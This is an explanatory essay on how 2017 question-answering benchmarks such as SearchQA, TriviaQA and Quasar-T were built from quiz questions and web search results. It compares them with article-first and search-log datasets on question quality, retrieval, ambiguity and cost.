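# Building question-answering benchmarks from quiz questions and web search results

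## Starting from a question instead of an article

Question-answering systems take a question in ordinary words and return the answer itself, rather than a list of documents as a search engine would. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, often with some text for the system to read. For many of the large benchmarks of the mid-2010s, someone chose an article first, and people or programs then made questions about it. In 2017, three research groups started instead with existing quiz questions, from television and trivia websites, and used a search engine to find text for them. Their datasets are SearchQA, TriviaQA and Quasar-T.

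These datasets combine two tasks, reading comprehension and open-domain question answering. In reading comprehension, a system answers a question from a text that comes with it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short passage on the weather, which mentions that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The system has to locate the right clause and work out that "under" marks a cause here, not a place. In open-domain question answering, a system answers factual questions on any subject without being given a text containing the answer in advance, so it also has to find the passage.

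Most open-domain systems split that job between a retriever, which finds text for a question, and a reader, which produces an answer from that text. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduces one such system, DrQA, which uses all of English Wikipedia as its source. One of the paper's sample questions is how many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933. The retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in each of about five million articles and passes the five best matches to the reader. The reader, a neural network, picks the stretch of words in those articles most likely to be the answer. If the retriever misses every article containing the answer, the reader cannot find it, because it can only copy answers from the text it receives.

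Organised testing of the open-domain task goes back to 1999, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a question answering track at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The track, which NIST's *Overview* describes as the first large-scale evaluation of its type, had 200 questions. According to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data*, participants and NIST assessors supplied most of them, and two were not scored because the judges found no answer in the document collection. The following year's track used questions from actual users, which made the task considerably harder, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2000).

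IBM's Watson, built to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against human champions, brought quiz questions into this line of work. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe how it analysed a question, searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and other works for several hundred candidate answers, and then scored the evidence for each. It had no access to the web during play. The engineers tuned the search step until the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions, and wrote that the system had "no hope" on the rest.

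### Datasets that begin with an article

A few hundred questions are enough to rank systems, but a neural network needs far more to learn from. The first cheap way to get that many was article-first construction, in which the makers of a dataset choose a text and then write questions about it.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, obtained about a million questions without writing any. The websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail* summarize each story in a few bullet points above or beside it. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point and had the system restore it from the story. For example, a *Daily Mail* story about a BBC producer allegedly struck by the presenter Jeremy Clarkson gave the query "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". The missing name, Oisin Tymon, occurs in the story. Because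 the bullet points paraphrase the story, a system cannot simply look for the identical sentence with the gap filled in.

Hermann and colleagues also wanted to stop systems from answering from general knowledge. A program that had only counted word sequences in the *Daily Mail* would complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without using the article. They therefore replaced every name with an arbitrary code, so that Oisin Tymon became "ent193", and reshuffled the codes each time a system processed the example. They discarded any query whose answer did not appear in the story.

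Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote the questions for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly chose 536 articles from the 10,000 that ranked highest on a measure of how Wikipedia's pages link to one another. They split the articles into 23,215 paragraphs, leaving out any shorter than 500 characters. The crowdworkers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. They were asked to use their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting. They produced 107,785 questions with answers.

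Under either procedure, the text that accompanies a question is bound to be relevant, because the question came from it. When Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the SQuAD test questions to more workers, at least one worker called the question unanswerable in only 2.6 percent of cases. The text is also likely to be well written, since journalists or Wikipedia's editors wrote it and the dataset's makers chose it.

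The procedure can also produce questions that make sense only with their paragraph. SQuAD includes the question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?", and nobody could tell which faculty it means without the accompanying paragraph about one university's staff. Chen and colleagues tested DrQA on SQuAD questions without the paragraphs, giving it all of Wikipedia to search. The five articles that its retriever returned contained the answer's words for 77.8 percent of the questions, so the component that extracts answers had no chance of finding them for more than a fifth. The 77.8 percent figure overstates the retriever's success, because a short answer such as a number can appear in an article by chance.

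Article-first datasets can still be good tests of reading. Hermann and colleagues designed theirs to measure reading separately from other skills. But a high score on such a test is not good evidence that a system could answer questions from the web.

### The case for beginning with the question

*SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, April 2017) starts from that gap. It describes a complete question answering system as one that reads and reformulates a question, sends the result to a search engine, and then composes an answer from the query and the documents returned. Many of those documents will be irrelevant and some barely grammatical, and training a model only on hand-picked passages does not prepare it for them.

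The SearchQA team started with existing question-answer pairs instead of articles, and then found text for them. They collected the questions from J! Archive, a website that keeps past *Jeopardy!* clues, searched Google for each one, and stored the snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. The snippets retrieved for a question make up its context, which has 49.6 snippets on average, each about 37 words long. The team left the selection of relevant snippets to Google's ranking, whose rules they could not see. They considered this an advantage because a working system would be in the same position.

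The argument is good for the third stage, because SearchQA gives a reader the kind of input that a search engine produces. It is weaker for the other two. Dunn and colleagues used each clue as the query without reformulating it. They ran the searches once, when they built the dataset, so a system that takes the test reads stored results and never searches. They were open about this and classed SearchQA as "closed-world", meaning that the stored snippets suffice to answer every question. They had removed the questions whose snippets did not contain the answer.

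Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, show how far one can go with the first stage on such data. They trained a program to rewrite each SearchQA clue in 20 ways and choose among the answers that came back. But the rewritten clues went to a reader that used only the stored snippets. Better wording could help the reader find an answer in those snippets, but it couldn't retrieve pages missing from the original Google results.

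Two other teams reached the same design in the same year for different reasons. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, worried more about the questions than the text. Someone who writes a question while looking at a paragraph tends to follow the paragraph, and separating question writing from finding the text removes that influence. They found that 40 percent of a sample of TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia text required combining information from several sentences, while the SQuAD team had found 13.6 percent in theirs. Part of that difference may come from the length of the texts, since the relevant information can be spread more widely in a whole article than in a paragraph. Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017), in *QUASAR*, objected that datasets which begin with a passage leave out the work of searching for passages and resolving conflicts between candidate answers from different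 passages.

### From a clue to its record

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement with the answer left out. In an example from Ferrucci and colleagues, the clue states that "this drug" eases ADD, an attention disorder, with few side effects, and the contestant must respond "What is Ritalin?" Each clue has a dollar value that rises with difficulty and belongs to a category, which may be a pun or a plain heading such as "history".

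The sample record that Dunn and colleagues print comes from show number 6044, which aired on 16 December 2010. The clue cites Guinness and describes the fictional language with the most users, and the answer is "Klingon". Below the clue is a search result with its address, its title, "Klingon - Wikipedia", and a snippet. Unlike a SQuAD paragraph, which is continuous prose, the snippet consists of fragments of the article separated by dots. It first describes the Klingons as a fictional warrior species, then mentions a dictionary, a book of sayings and someone who portrayed the character Montgomery Scott. The language and Guinness World Records appear together only in a later fragment. A person can easily work out the answer from these fragments.

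According to the field list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, a full record holds the category, air date, clue, dollar value, answer, round and show number, followed by the addresses, titles, snippets and related links of the search results. The printed example shows only one of the dozens of search results in a real record.

*Evidence Aggregation for Answer Re-Ranking in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), which uses all three quiz-based datasets, gives a clearer view of several results side by side. One question asks for the more popular name of the Londonderry Air. Four of the retrieved passages contain the right answer, "Danny Boy", though one of them reads "londonderry air danny boy music ftse london i love you" and explains nothing. Another passage says that people sometimes call the melody "the tune from county derry", and a reader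 model given only that passage answered "tune from county".

A second question asks which physicist, mathematician and astronomer discovered the first four moons of Jupiter. The search returned accurate, well-written passages describing Isaac Newton as a physicist, mathematician and astronomer, but none of them mentioned Jupiter. For Galileo, one passage matched the professions and another matched the moons. Readers would hardly ever face this situation in an article-first dataset, which gives them a single passage containing the answer.

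### SearchQA, TriviaQA and Quasar-T

| Dataset | Source of questions | Source of text | Questions | Unit of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues from J! Archive | Google results | 140,461 | Snippets, about 37 words each |
| TriviaQA | 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Bing results and Wikipedia articles | 95,956 | Whole documents, about 2,900 words each |
| Quasar-T | A trivia collection that a Reddit user released | ClueWeb09, about a billion web pages from early 2009 | 43,013 | Single sentences, or page extracts of up to 2,048 characters |

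The question counts are not quite comparable, because those for SearchQA and TriviaQA include only questions whose retrieved text contains the answer, while the Quasar-T count also includes questions for which the search failed. The differences in the last column matter more to a reading model. SearchQA gives it many fragments, TriviaQA gives it documents several pages long, and Quasar-T lets the researcher choose between sentences and longer extracts.

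TREC had already started from questions in 1999. The three datasets were larger because they used questions that other people had already written and answered. Dunn and colleagues name MS MARCO, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, as the dataset most similar to SearchQA. It pairs queries typed by Bing users with snippets from the search engine, but the queries came without answers, so people had to write the answers. Quiz questions already have answers, though they differ from what users type into a search box.

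Researchers still use this material. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) includes SearchQA among its tasks for tuning the instructions given to language models. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) runs a language model on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 41 seasons of the show.

Dataset builders who start from a question give up the guarantees that come with a chosen article. Instead, they need rules for which questions to include, how to search, what to discard, and when to count an answer as correct. They have to work out how to set these rules so that the dataset is a sound test, and whether it still resembles what a real retrieval system has to handle after filtering.

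## Choosing the questions

Teams that build a question-first dataset can only pick a good collection of questions and discard the ones they don't want. In 2017, the three teams picked collections of very different quality, and their rules for the questions were simple.

### Three collections and their cleaning

For SearchQA, Dunn and colleagues collected every clue on J! Archive, all written by professional television writers. They split the data by air date, so that systems train on clues from older shows and are tested on clues from later ones. They also kept only clues with answers of three words or fewer. This limit suits programs that copy short phrases from a text, but it excludes longer book and film titles, such as *The Guns of Navarone*, which is an answer in TriviaQA.

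For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped those with fewer than four tokens (words or punctuation marks), since most of these were too simple or too vague. The questions they kept average 14 words. The rule is crude, but very short questions are a problem. In *You Make me Feel like a Natural Question*, Kabir, Sung and colleagues cite the *Jeopardy!* clue "Hits hard", which the TriviaQA rule would have removed. The expected answer was "socks" or "belts", but nobody could work that out without knowing that the category was "Clothing words". Dunn and colleagues mention no minimum length. They stored the category with each clue but sent only the clue to Google.

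Dhingra and colleagues had the roughest material, a set of just under 54,000 trivia questions released by a Reddit user called 007craft in December 2015. The questions came from several sources, whose makers had taken varying care over formatting, spelling and accuracy. The team removed entries that their software could not parse, and all true/false and multiple-choice questions. Neither format suits a search task, because finding the word "true" in a web page does not answer a question, and a multiple-choice question may make no sense without its options. About 52,000 questions remained. The team lost roughly 9,000 more at the search stage because they produced invalid queries or the search returned nothing.

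This sort of cleaning catches formatting faults but misses faults in the content. Many of the Quasar-T questions are fine, such as the one asking who recorded "Rocket Man". But one asks what Disney paid Robin Williams for *Aladdin*, and the stored answer is "Scale $485 day + Picasso Painting", which no web page is likely to contain in those words. Another asks for the birth totem for March in Earth Medicine. The stored answer is the falcon, so a system that answered "wolf" would be marked wrong, although Dhingra and colleagues point out that both are totems for March.

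### What quiz writers contribute

Quiz questions come with answers, don't depend on any text, and are often written by skilled writers. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) argue that running a benchmark is much like running a trivia tournament, and that quiz organisers have spent decades learning how questions go wrong. Many of their examples come from Quizbowl, a team competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, from obscure to familiar, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. A 2005 question about the television doctor Gregory House includes the clue that he lives at 221B, and the same sentence specifies that he is "not Sherlock Holmes". Under the style guides, writers should name the type of answer early and specify how exact a date has to be. After the author finishes, a subject editor looks for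 remaining ambiguities, and another editor checks the whole set for variety and consistent difficulty.

This is good evidence about Quizbowl, but none of the three 2017 teams names Quizbowl as a source. Of the sources they used, *Jeopardy!* probably comes closest to Quizbowl in how carefully its questions are written, since the programme has professional writers and judges. The questions in the Reddit collection are written much less carefully, as the March totem example shows. The argument from skill is therefore stronger for SearchQA than for Quasar-T, and for TriviaQA it depends on which of the 14 websites a question came from.

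### What TriviaQA's questions look like

Joshi and colleagues examined 200 of their questions by hand. In 73.5 percent of them, the wording indicates a fairly specific type of answer, as in "What fragrant essential oil is obtained from Damask Rose?" Another 15.5 percent indicate only a broad type, for example by starting with "who". Thirty-four percent give a time frame, and 9 percent involve a comparison, such as asking for the largest type of frog. The average question mentions 1.77 entities, such as particular people, places or works.

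The answers are more uniform. The team found that 92.85 percent are titles of Wikipedia articles, 4.17 percent are numerical, and the rest are other phrases. These percentages don't give whole numbers out of 200, so the team presumably classified fewer answers than questions. Wikipedia titles include common nouns such as "barber" and "soup" as well as proper names, but a typical TriviaQA question still describes a thing and asks for its name.

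For a second analysis, the team took 100 questions with Wikipedia text and compared each with the sentences that answer it. After they turned the question into a statement, its grammatical structure did not match that of the answer sentence in 69 percent of cases. In 41 percent, the main link between the two was a synonym. For example, one question asks what people commonly call solid CO2, and the text has "the frozen solid form of CO2, known as dry ice". In 17 percent, the reader needed outside knowledge. For example, to name the female member of Eurythmics from a sentence that lists Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart, the reader must know which is a woman's name. The 40 percent that need several sentences come from this same sample. For 100 questions with web pages, the figures were similar, at 65, 39, 17 and 35 percent in the same order.

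Joshi and colleagues take these figures as support for collecting questions separately from text. The figures show that a reader cannot get far by looking for a sentence that repeats the question's wording and fills in the answer. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to find the text. One example of a grammatical mismatch is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", which the text answers with "The 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt was actually two pivotal battles". The sentences differ in structure, but any search engine would connect them through the name of the battle.

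Quiz questions also tend to contain more clues than are needed to answer them. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Joshi and colleagues point out that the last fact is enough to identify Brigham Young. The extra clues give a contestant more chances to remember the answer and a search engine more words to match.

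### Questions from people who want to know

The main alternative is to take questions from search engine logs. For *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled about a million questions from Bing's logs, using a trained classifier to separate questions from other queries. Some contain typing errors, and some are barely sentences. A user who wants to know Barack Obama's age, for example, may type only "barack obama age". Paid editors wrote the answers using about ten retrieved passages per question, and could mark a question as unanswerable. They found some questions difficult, especially in fields they did not know.

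These users mostly wanted descriptions or numbers rather than names. One MS MARCO user, for example, asked about student aid with the question "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". An automatic classifier labeled 53 percent of the MS MARCO questions as calling for a description, 26 percent as calling for a number, and about 21 percent as calling for a person, place or other entity. In TriviaQA, 92.85 percent of answers are Wikipedia titles. The two datasets use different categories, but the difference in results is too large for that to explain it.

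Google's equivalent, *Natural Questions*, appeared in 2019. Its questions average eight words, according to Kabir and colleagues, while single sentences from Quizbowl average 22. Google selected the queries by rules, for instance that a query should start with "who", "when" or "where" followed by certain verbs. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes the resulting questions as simple, short and information-seeking, and TriviaQA's as less information-seeking and more varied in wording.

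Subject matter differs too. Kabir and colleagues describe Quizbowl as more academic, while *Natural Questions* has more sport and popular culture. *Jeopardy!* and pub quizzes each have their own common subjects. Quiz writers choose facts they think are interesting, so few would ask about the rules for student aid in Ontario.

The same fact can be worded differently for a quiz show, a pub quiz and a web search. SearchQA includes a *Jeopardy!* clue about Klingon, the fictional language with the most users, that credits Guinness and mentions who devised the language. A pub-quiz version might read, "According to Guinness World Records, which fictional language, invented for *Star Trek*, has the most speakers?" Someone who was just curious might type "most spoken made up language".

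The two quiz versions contain plenty of useful detail for a search engine. "Guinness" alone helps a great deal, since the snippet that Google returned for the clue mentions Guinness World Records. The person typing the query leaves it out, probably because they don't know who keeps the record. The typed query is also ambiguous because it doesn't exclude Esperanto, an invented language with far more speakers than Klingon. And someone who has already heard of Klingon is more likely to type "how many people speak klingon" to look up a fact about it, whereas a quiz player is given the facts and has to supply the name.

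### The argument about askers who know the answer

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, based an objection on this difference. People who write a question for others to solve already know the answer, and they put in hints that someone looking for the answer would not have. Lee and colleagues compare "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", from *Natural Questions*, with a TriviaQA question about what the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* called his home in Hollywood. The hints often repeat words from the page with the answer, so simple word matching will find that page. A retriever that can connect a question to a passage in different words therefore gains little on a benchmark full of such questions. The problem is worse in SQuAD, because its question writers had the paragraph in front of them.

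To test this, Lee and colleagues gave the same kind of reader two different retrievers. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the question words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The other was a trained retriever that turns the question and each passage into separate lists of 128 numbers and looks for the passage whose list is closest to the question's. Both searched 13 million passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the system's answer matched a reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters. WebQuestions and CuratedTrec are two smaller sets of questions from search-engine users.

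| Dataset | Did the writer know the answer? | Word matching (BM25) | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Questions* | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

The trained retriever beat BM25 by about 7 to 19 points on all three datasets whose questions came from people who wanted to know the answers, and lost on the other two. This fits the argument well, but there are only five datasets, and they differ in more than whether the question writers knew the answers. SQuAD's questions all come from 536 articles, which Lee and colleagues say makes it unsuitable for training a retriever. They also attribute part of the result to their retriever, since 128 numbers cannot record every word of a passage as precisely as BM25 does. On TriviaQA, the dataset that matters most here,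 the gap is only two points, so a better trained retriever might well have won there too.

The argument is consistent with what Joshi and colleagues found. BM25 ignores grammar, so a question can differ from its answer sentence in structure and still share the name that leads to the right page. TriviaQA can therefore be hard for a reading model but easy for a retriever. This is a limitation in a dataset meant to test both, though a smaller one for SearchQA, which already includes Google's search results.

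Lee and colleagues acknowledged that search logs also have biases. Users do not supply answers, so annotators must find them with automatic tools, and the answers then lean towards whatever the tools return. The researchers called all these biases "properties of the datasets rather than actionable criticisms", because nobody knows how to collect a truly unbiased set at a reasonable cost.

### Ambiguity in real queries

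Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that trivia questions are "fake", in the sense that the asker already knows the answer, but argue that final exam questions are too, and that the ambiguity of real queries is a worse defect. One question in *Natural Questions* reads "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics", and the reference answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and the question could also refer to field hockey, which is an Olympic sport as well. The annotators assumed it meant the men's ice hockey team because the Wikipedia pages they were given were about that team. A system that answers 1998 is marked wrong for making a different assumption, and its developers may then train it to share the annotators' assumptions.

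Questions like the hockey one are common. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from *Natural Questions*. When workers found more than one answer, they rewrote the question so that each version had only one. More than half of the development and test questions had more than one answer. Often the ambiguity becomes apparent only when one starts reading. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common ambiguity was about which event the question meant (39 percent), followed by which property (27 percent), such as whether to count bonus episodes of a series, and which person or thing (23 percent).

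*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reserves "ambiguous" for questions with incompatible interpretations, and treats a question with one meaning and many correct answers as unambiguous. The hockey question has both incompatible interpretations and multiple answers within an interpretation. If it means the men's ice hockey team, 1960 and 1980 are both correct, while 1998 and 2018 are correct under another reading. The March totem question, with the answers falcon and wolf, looks more like an unambiguous question with two correct answers. A benchmark that stores only one answer will penalise correct replies to both kinds of question.

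Kabir and colleagues tried to measure whether quiz questions are clearer. They used a program to rewrite Quizbowl clues as short questions in the style of Google queries, then ran two automatic classifiers to detect ambiguity. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, flagged 63 percent of *Natural Questions* and 27 percent of the rewritten clues as ambiguous. A classifier from Min and colleagues flagged 68 and 25 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the classifiers, and the only trivia they cover is Quizbowl, the most heavily edited kind. Boyd-Graber is also a co-author of this study, so it is not an independent check on his earlier argument.

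Whether ambiguity is a defect depends on what a benchmark is for. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* distinguishes two purposes. The "Cranfield" purpose, named after the place where early experiments with library catalogues were done, is to serve users, so a good system answers what users ask. The "Manchester" purpose, named after the city where Alan Turing worked on machine intelligence, is to find out what the answerer can do. The paper puts *Natural Questions* and MS MARCO in the first group and trivia in the second. An ambiguous question is a poor exam question, because a candidate who answers wrongly may have lacked the knowledge or just guessed the wrong meaning. But users do ask ambiguous questions, and a system that serves them has to handle those questions.

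Boyd-Graber and Börschinger agree with that last point. They want datasets to make ambiguity an explicit part of the task, for example by rewarding a system that asks which team the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models generally answered Min and colleagues' unambiguous questions better than their ambiguous ones, with or without retrieved text. The models rarely asked for clarification, even when they could recognise the ambiguity. A benchmark of well-edited quiz questions would not reveal this weakness.

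SearchQA falls between the two purposes because its snippets suit the aim of serving users, but its questions come from a contest. Dunn and colleagues suggested comparing it with MS MARCO to see how the type of question affects a system.

### What questions cost

Commissioned questions can be cheap. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid SQuAD's crowdworkers $9 an hour. At four minutes per paragraph, the whole dataset would have cost about $14,000, or 13 cents a question. This estimate excludes extra answers for the test questions, the crowdsourcing platform's fees and the researchers' time. At the same rate, a set of questions as large as SearchQA would have cost about $18,000.

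More carefully written questions cost far more. According to *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), writers received $2.00 per question, or about $15 an hour, plus a $1.00 bonus in some tasks if the question fooled a model. Five other workers then checked each question for 40 cents each, bringing the basic price to $4.00. At that price, a set the size of SearchQA would cost about $560,000. This is probably a better comparison for quiz questions than SQuAD, because SQuAD's writers, who were paid 13 cents a question, worked in a hurry and were looking at the answer.

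Microsoft and Google get questions for free from their search logs, but they have to pay people to find the answers. Few university groups have such logs. Google has not published what *Natural Questions* cost. Kabir and colleagues infer that it was expensive, given that the process was complicated and nobody has repeated it since 2019.

Kabir and colleagues wrote a program to make trivia clues resemble search queries, which cost more to collect. Its rules, developed in under 100 hours, split a clue into single facts and replace phrases such as "this author" with "what author". From a *Jeopardy!* clue about a small, red summer fruit with seeds on the outside that often tops shortcake, it produces two questions, one about the seeds and one about the shortcake. The team trained question answering systems on rewritten Quizbowl clues alone and tested them on *Natural Questions*. On average, the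 systems scored within about six points of the same systems trained on *Natural Questions* itself, on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The program does make mistakes, such as turning a clue about an author whose character goes on holiday with a friend called Raymond into a question about which author went on holiday with him. The rewritten questions also still ask mostly for names, so they resemble search queries more in form than in purpose.

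Researchers get quiz questions for free only because other people have already written them, and those people may not have agreed to this use. Kabir and colleagues note that the Quizbowl community shares its questions under a Creative Commons licence, but that nobody knows how the original writers of the SearchQA and TriviaQA questions feel about researchers using them.

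## Retrieving the text

The three teams turned each question into a search query and stored the results. They searched different collections and kept very different amounts of text, so the reading task differs between datasets.

### The three procedures

Dunn and colleagues sent each *Jeopardy!* clue to Google unchanged and dropped any clue for which Google returned fewer than 40 web pages. For the rest, they kept what Google showed for each result, including a short snippet of text, but not the full page. Each question has about 50 snippets, which together form a context of about 1,850 tokens, or three to four printed pages. They gave no reason for the 40-page minimum. One effect is that the contexts are nearly equal in size, whereas a real search for something obscure may return much less.

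Joshi and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing web search API, a service that lets programs submit searches and receive the results as data. For each TriviaQA question, they collected the addresses of the top 50 results, removed quiz sites, and downloaded the top ten pages. They threw out PDFs and badly formatted documents. The remaining documents included news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries.

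Their second source was Wikipedia. A program called TAGME, which recognises mentions of Wikipedia subjects in a text, picked out the people, places and works named in each question, and the team added the article on each. This works well when the article also mentions the answer. For example, one question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and a text about the campaign mentions *The Guns of Navarone*. It works less well for "What was photographed for the first time in October 1959", which names only a date.

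For each question, the finished dataset has about six documents totaling roughly 17,000 words, about ten times as much text as SearchQA has. Joshi and colleagues treated each web page as a separate exercise because they expected the same fact to appear on many pages, but they pooled the Wikipedia articles for a question because Wikipedia tends to state a fact only once.

Dhingra and colleagues searched ClueWeb09, a fixed corpus, which is a stored collection of documents that stays the same for everyone. Carnegie Mellon University built it in early 2009 by starting from a list of web addresses and following links from page to page (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, *ClueWeb22*, 2022). About half the pages are in English.

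Quasar-T converted each question into the query language of a ClueWeb09 search service, removed characters that the service could not handle, and retrieved 100 pages. It then prepared the text of these pages in two versions. The short version splits every page into sentences and cuts off each sentence at 200 characters. The long version keeps the first 2,048 characters of each page, around 350 words.

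In the second stage, they loaded the pieces for each question into a separate temporary index built with Lucene, an open-source search program, and searched again. A piece scored highly if it contained the exact wording of the question. Otherwise its score rose roughly with the number of question words in it. After removing duplicates, the team kept the 100 best sentences or the 20 best long extracts. The long version therefore consists of 20 page openings chosen from 100, so it misses answers halfway down a long page. It still contains the answer for 70 percent of test questions, compared with 68 percent for the sentences.

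### Whether the answer was in the query

Joshi and colleagues searched for each question without its answer so as not to bias the results. Dataset builders know the answers and could easily find better pages by including them in the search, but a system given only the question could not run the same search. If "Egypt" had been added to the question about the country where the Battle of El Alamein took place, Bing would have favoured pages that mention both the battle and Egypt.

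The Quasar-T paper is less clear about whether the queries included the answer. It says that in the first stage the team converted "each question-answer pair" into a query. For the second stage, it specifies that "the answer text was not included for this step", which seems to imply that the first query did include it. But a later passage says the answer string was "excluded from the query for the two-phase search", which covers both stages.

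The team probably left the answer out both times, since the later statement is the most explicit and "question-answer pair" may just be their term for a record. The results are inconclusive. About 30 percent of the questions have no answer in their final context, which seems like a lot if the search included the answer. But one or two extra words in a long query might barely change the ranking, and the second search could have dropped the pages those words brought in.

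The uncertainty affects anyone who uses Quasar-T to judge retrieval. The second search can only choose among the 100 pages from the first, so if the answer helped to select those pages, the dataset makes searching look easier than it is. Unlike a Google search from 2017, the first search could be repeated, because ClueWeb09 has not changed since 2009. A researcher with the same search software could run the questions with and without their answers and compare the pages with those in the dataset.

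### Snippets or whole pages

Dunn and colleagues stored Google's search snippets, which narrow each page to the parts that match the query. The answer may be close to the matching words, and fifty snippets are short enough for a small neural network to process together. The drawback is that the rest of the page is unavailable, even if the answer is two sentences beyond the end of the snippet.

Whole pages avoid that problem but contain a lot of irrelevant text. In ClueWeb22, a newer collection in the same series, the main text makes up only about 44 percent of the words on an average page, according to Overwijk and colleagues. Much of the rest is menus, headers, footers, advertisements and comments. Separating the main text from the rest is hard because a page's code does not fully determine what a visitor sees. A program has to download more than 50 other files on average to display one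 page as a browser would.

Dhingra and colleagues tested two neural readers on both versions of Quasar-T. GA, which can give only one-word answers, got 26.4 percent of all test questions exactly right from sentences and 24.4 percent from long extracts. BiDAF, which can answer with a phrase, got 25.9 and 18.5 percent. Short texts worked better, but part of the difference comes from the limited memory of computers at the time, which could not run BiDAF on more than ten sentences or more than one long extract.

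Language models can now take in far more text, and some newer benchmarks store complete pages. *CRAG* (2024) is a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model is given retrieved text to help it answer a question. For each question, it provides up to 50 results from the search engine Brave, with the full code of every page. It uses full pages instead of snippets because full pages contain more information and probably more noise, as in real use. It also includes simulated databases that a system can query.

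The amount of text was still a problem for teams in the competition that Meta ran on this material. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024) describes one entry. In two of the three tasks, each question came with five pages, which the team could process in detail. The third task had 50 pages per question, which would have taken too long to process that way. The team cut the pages into chunks of 1,024 tokens and ranked the chunks roughly before processing them in detail. This added a small search step, much as Dhingra and colleagues had done with Lucene.

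*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) uses both kinds of text. A search returns up to 20 results, each with only the first 100 characters of its best-matching passage. The system can then open any result and read up to about 40,000 characters of the page. People use search engines the same way, choosing a page by its snippet and then reading it. This seems better than either of the 2017 options, but it requires a system that can decide what to open, and the 2017 readers could not do that.

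### Adding hints to the query

*Jeopardy!* contestants see a category as well as a clue, but Dunn and colleagues searched Google using only the clue. Adding the category would have helped a great deal for some clues. A search for "Hits hard" is unlikely to find socks or belts, while adding the category "Clothing words" would at least point the search towards clothes. But many categories are puns, which add words unrelated to the subject, so including the category in every query would have improved some contexts and made others worse. The team did not compare searches with and without the category, so it is not known which effect would have been larger.

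Leaving the category out of the query is simpler, since the query is then exactly the question that a system has to answer. The category is still in the public record, so a reader can use it when choosing between candidates, but it can't recover pages that Google never returned. CRAG has the same limitation. According to *WeKnow-RAG* (2024), which describes another system for that benchmark, CRAG's stored pages come from searches with the question text as the query. A short question from an ordinary user may be a poor query, and a good system would rephrase it or search several times.

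### A commercial engine or a fixed corpus

Dunn and colleagues wanted "natural, realistic noise" in their contexts and thought a search engine in everyday use was the best source. That is a good reason if the aim is to test readers. Google ranked SearchQA's irrelevant snippets highly for the clue, so they are probably more misleading than passages picked at random.

Dhingra and colleagues objected that a commercial engine makes it difficult to vary the retrieval step in a controlled way. A researcher testing whether a new ranking formula leads to better answers can use ClueWeb09, change only the formula, and attribute any change in the score to it, because the pages and the reading model stay the same. They can't change the ranking or the collection in Google or Bing. They could re-rank the 50 stored results, but a better retriever might have found a page outside those 50.

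Google's results are a sensible choice for studying how to extract an answer from messy text, but of little use for studying how to find that text. Dhingra and colleagues wanted research on both steps together, so they needed a fixed corpus. They also wanted to stop systems from looking up answers on the websites the questions came from, which is easier when the benchmark's builders control the corpus.

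A fixed corpus goes out of date. The trivia collection behind Quasar-T appeared in December 2015, nearly seven years after the last page in ClueWeb09 was collected, so the pages can't be used to answer questions about anything that happened in between. Overwijk and colleagues, including one of the creators of ClueWeb09, wrote in 2022 that the older collections no longer represented the web accurately.

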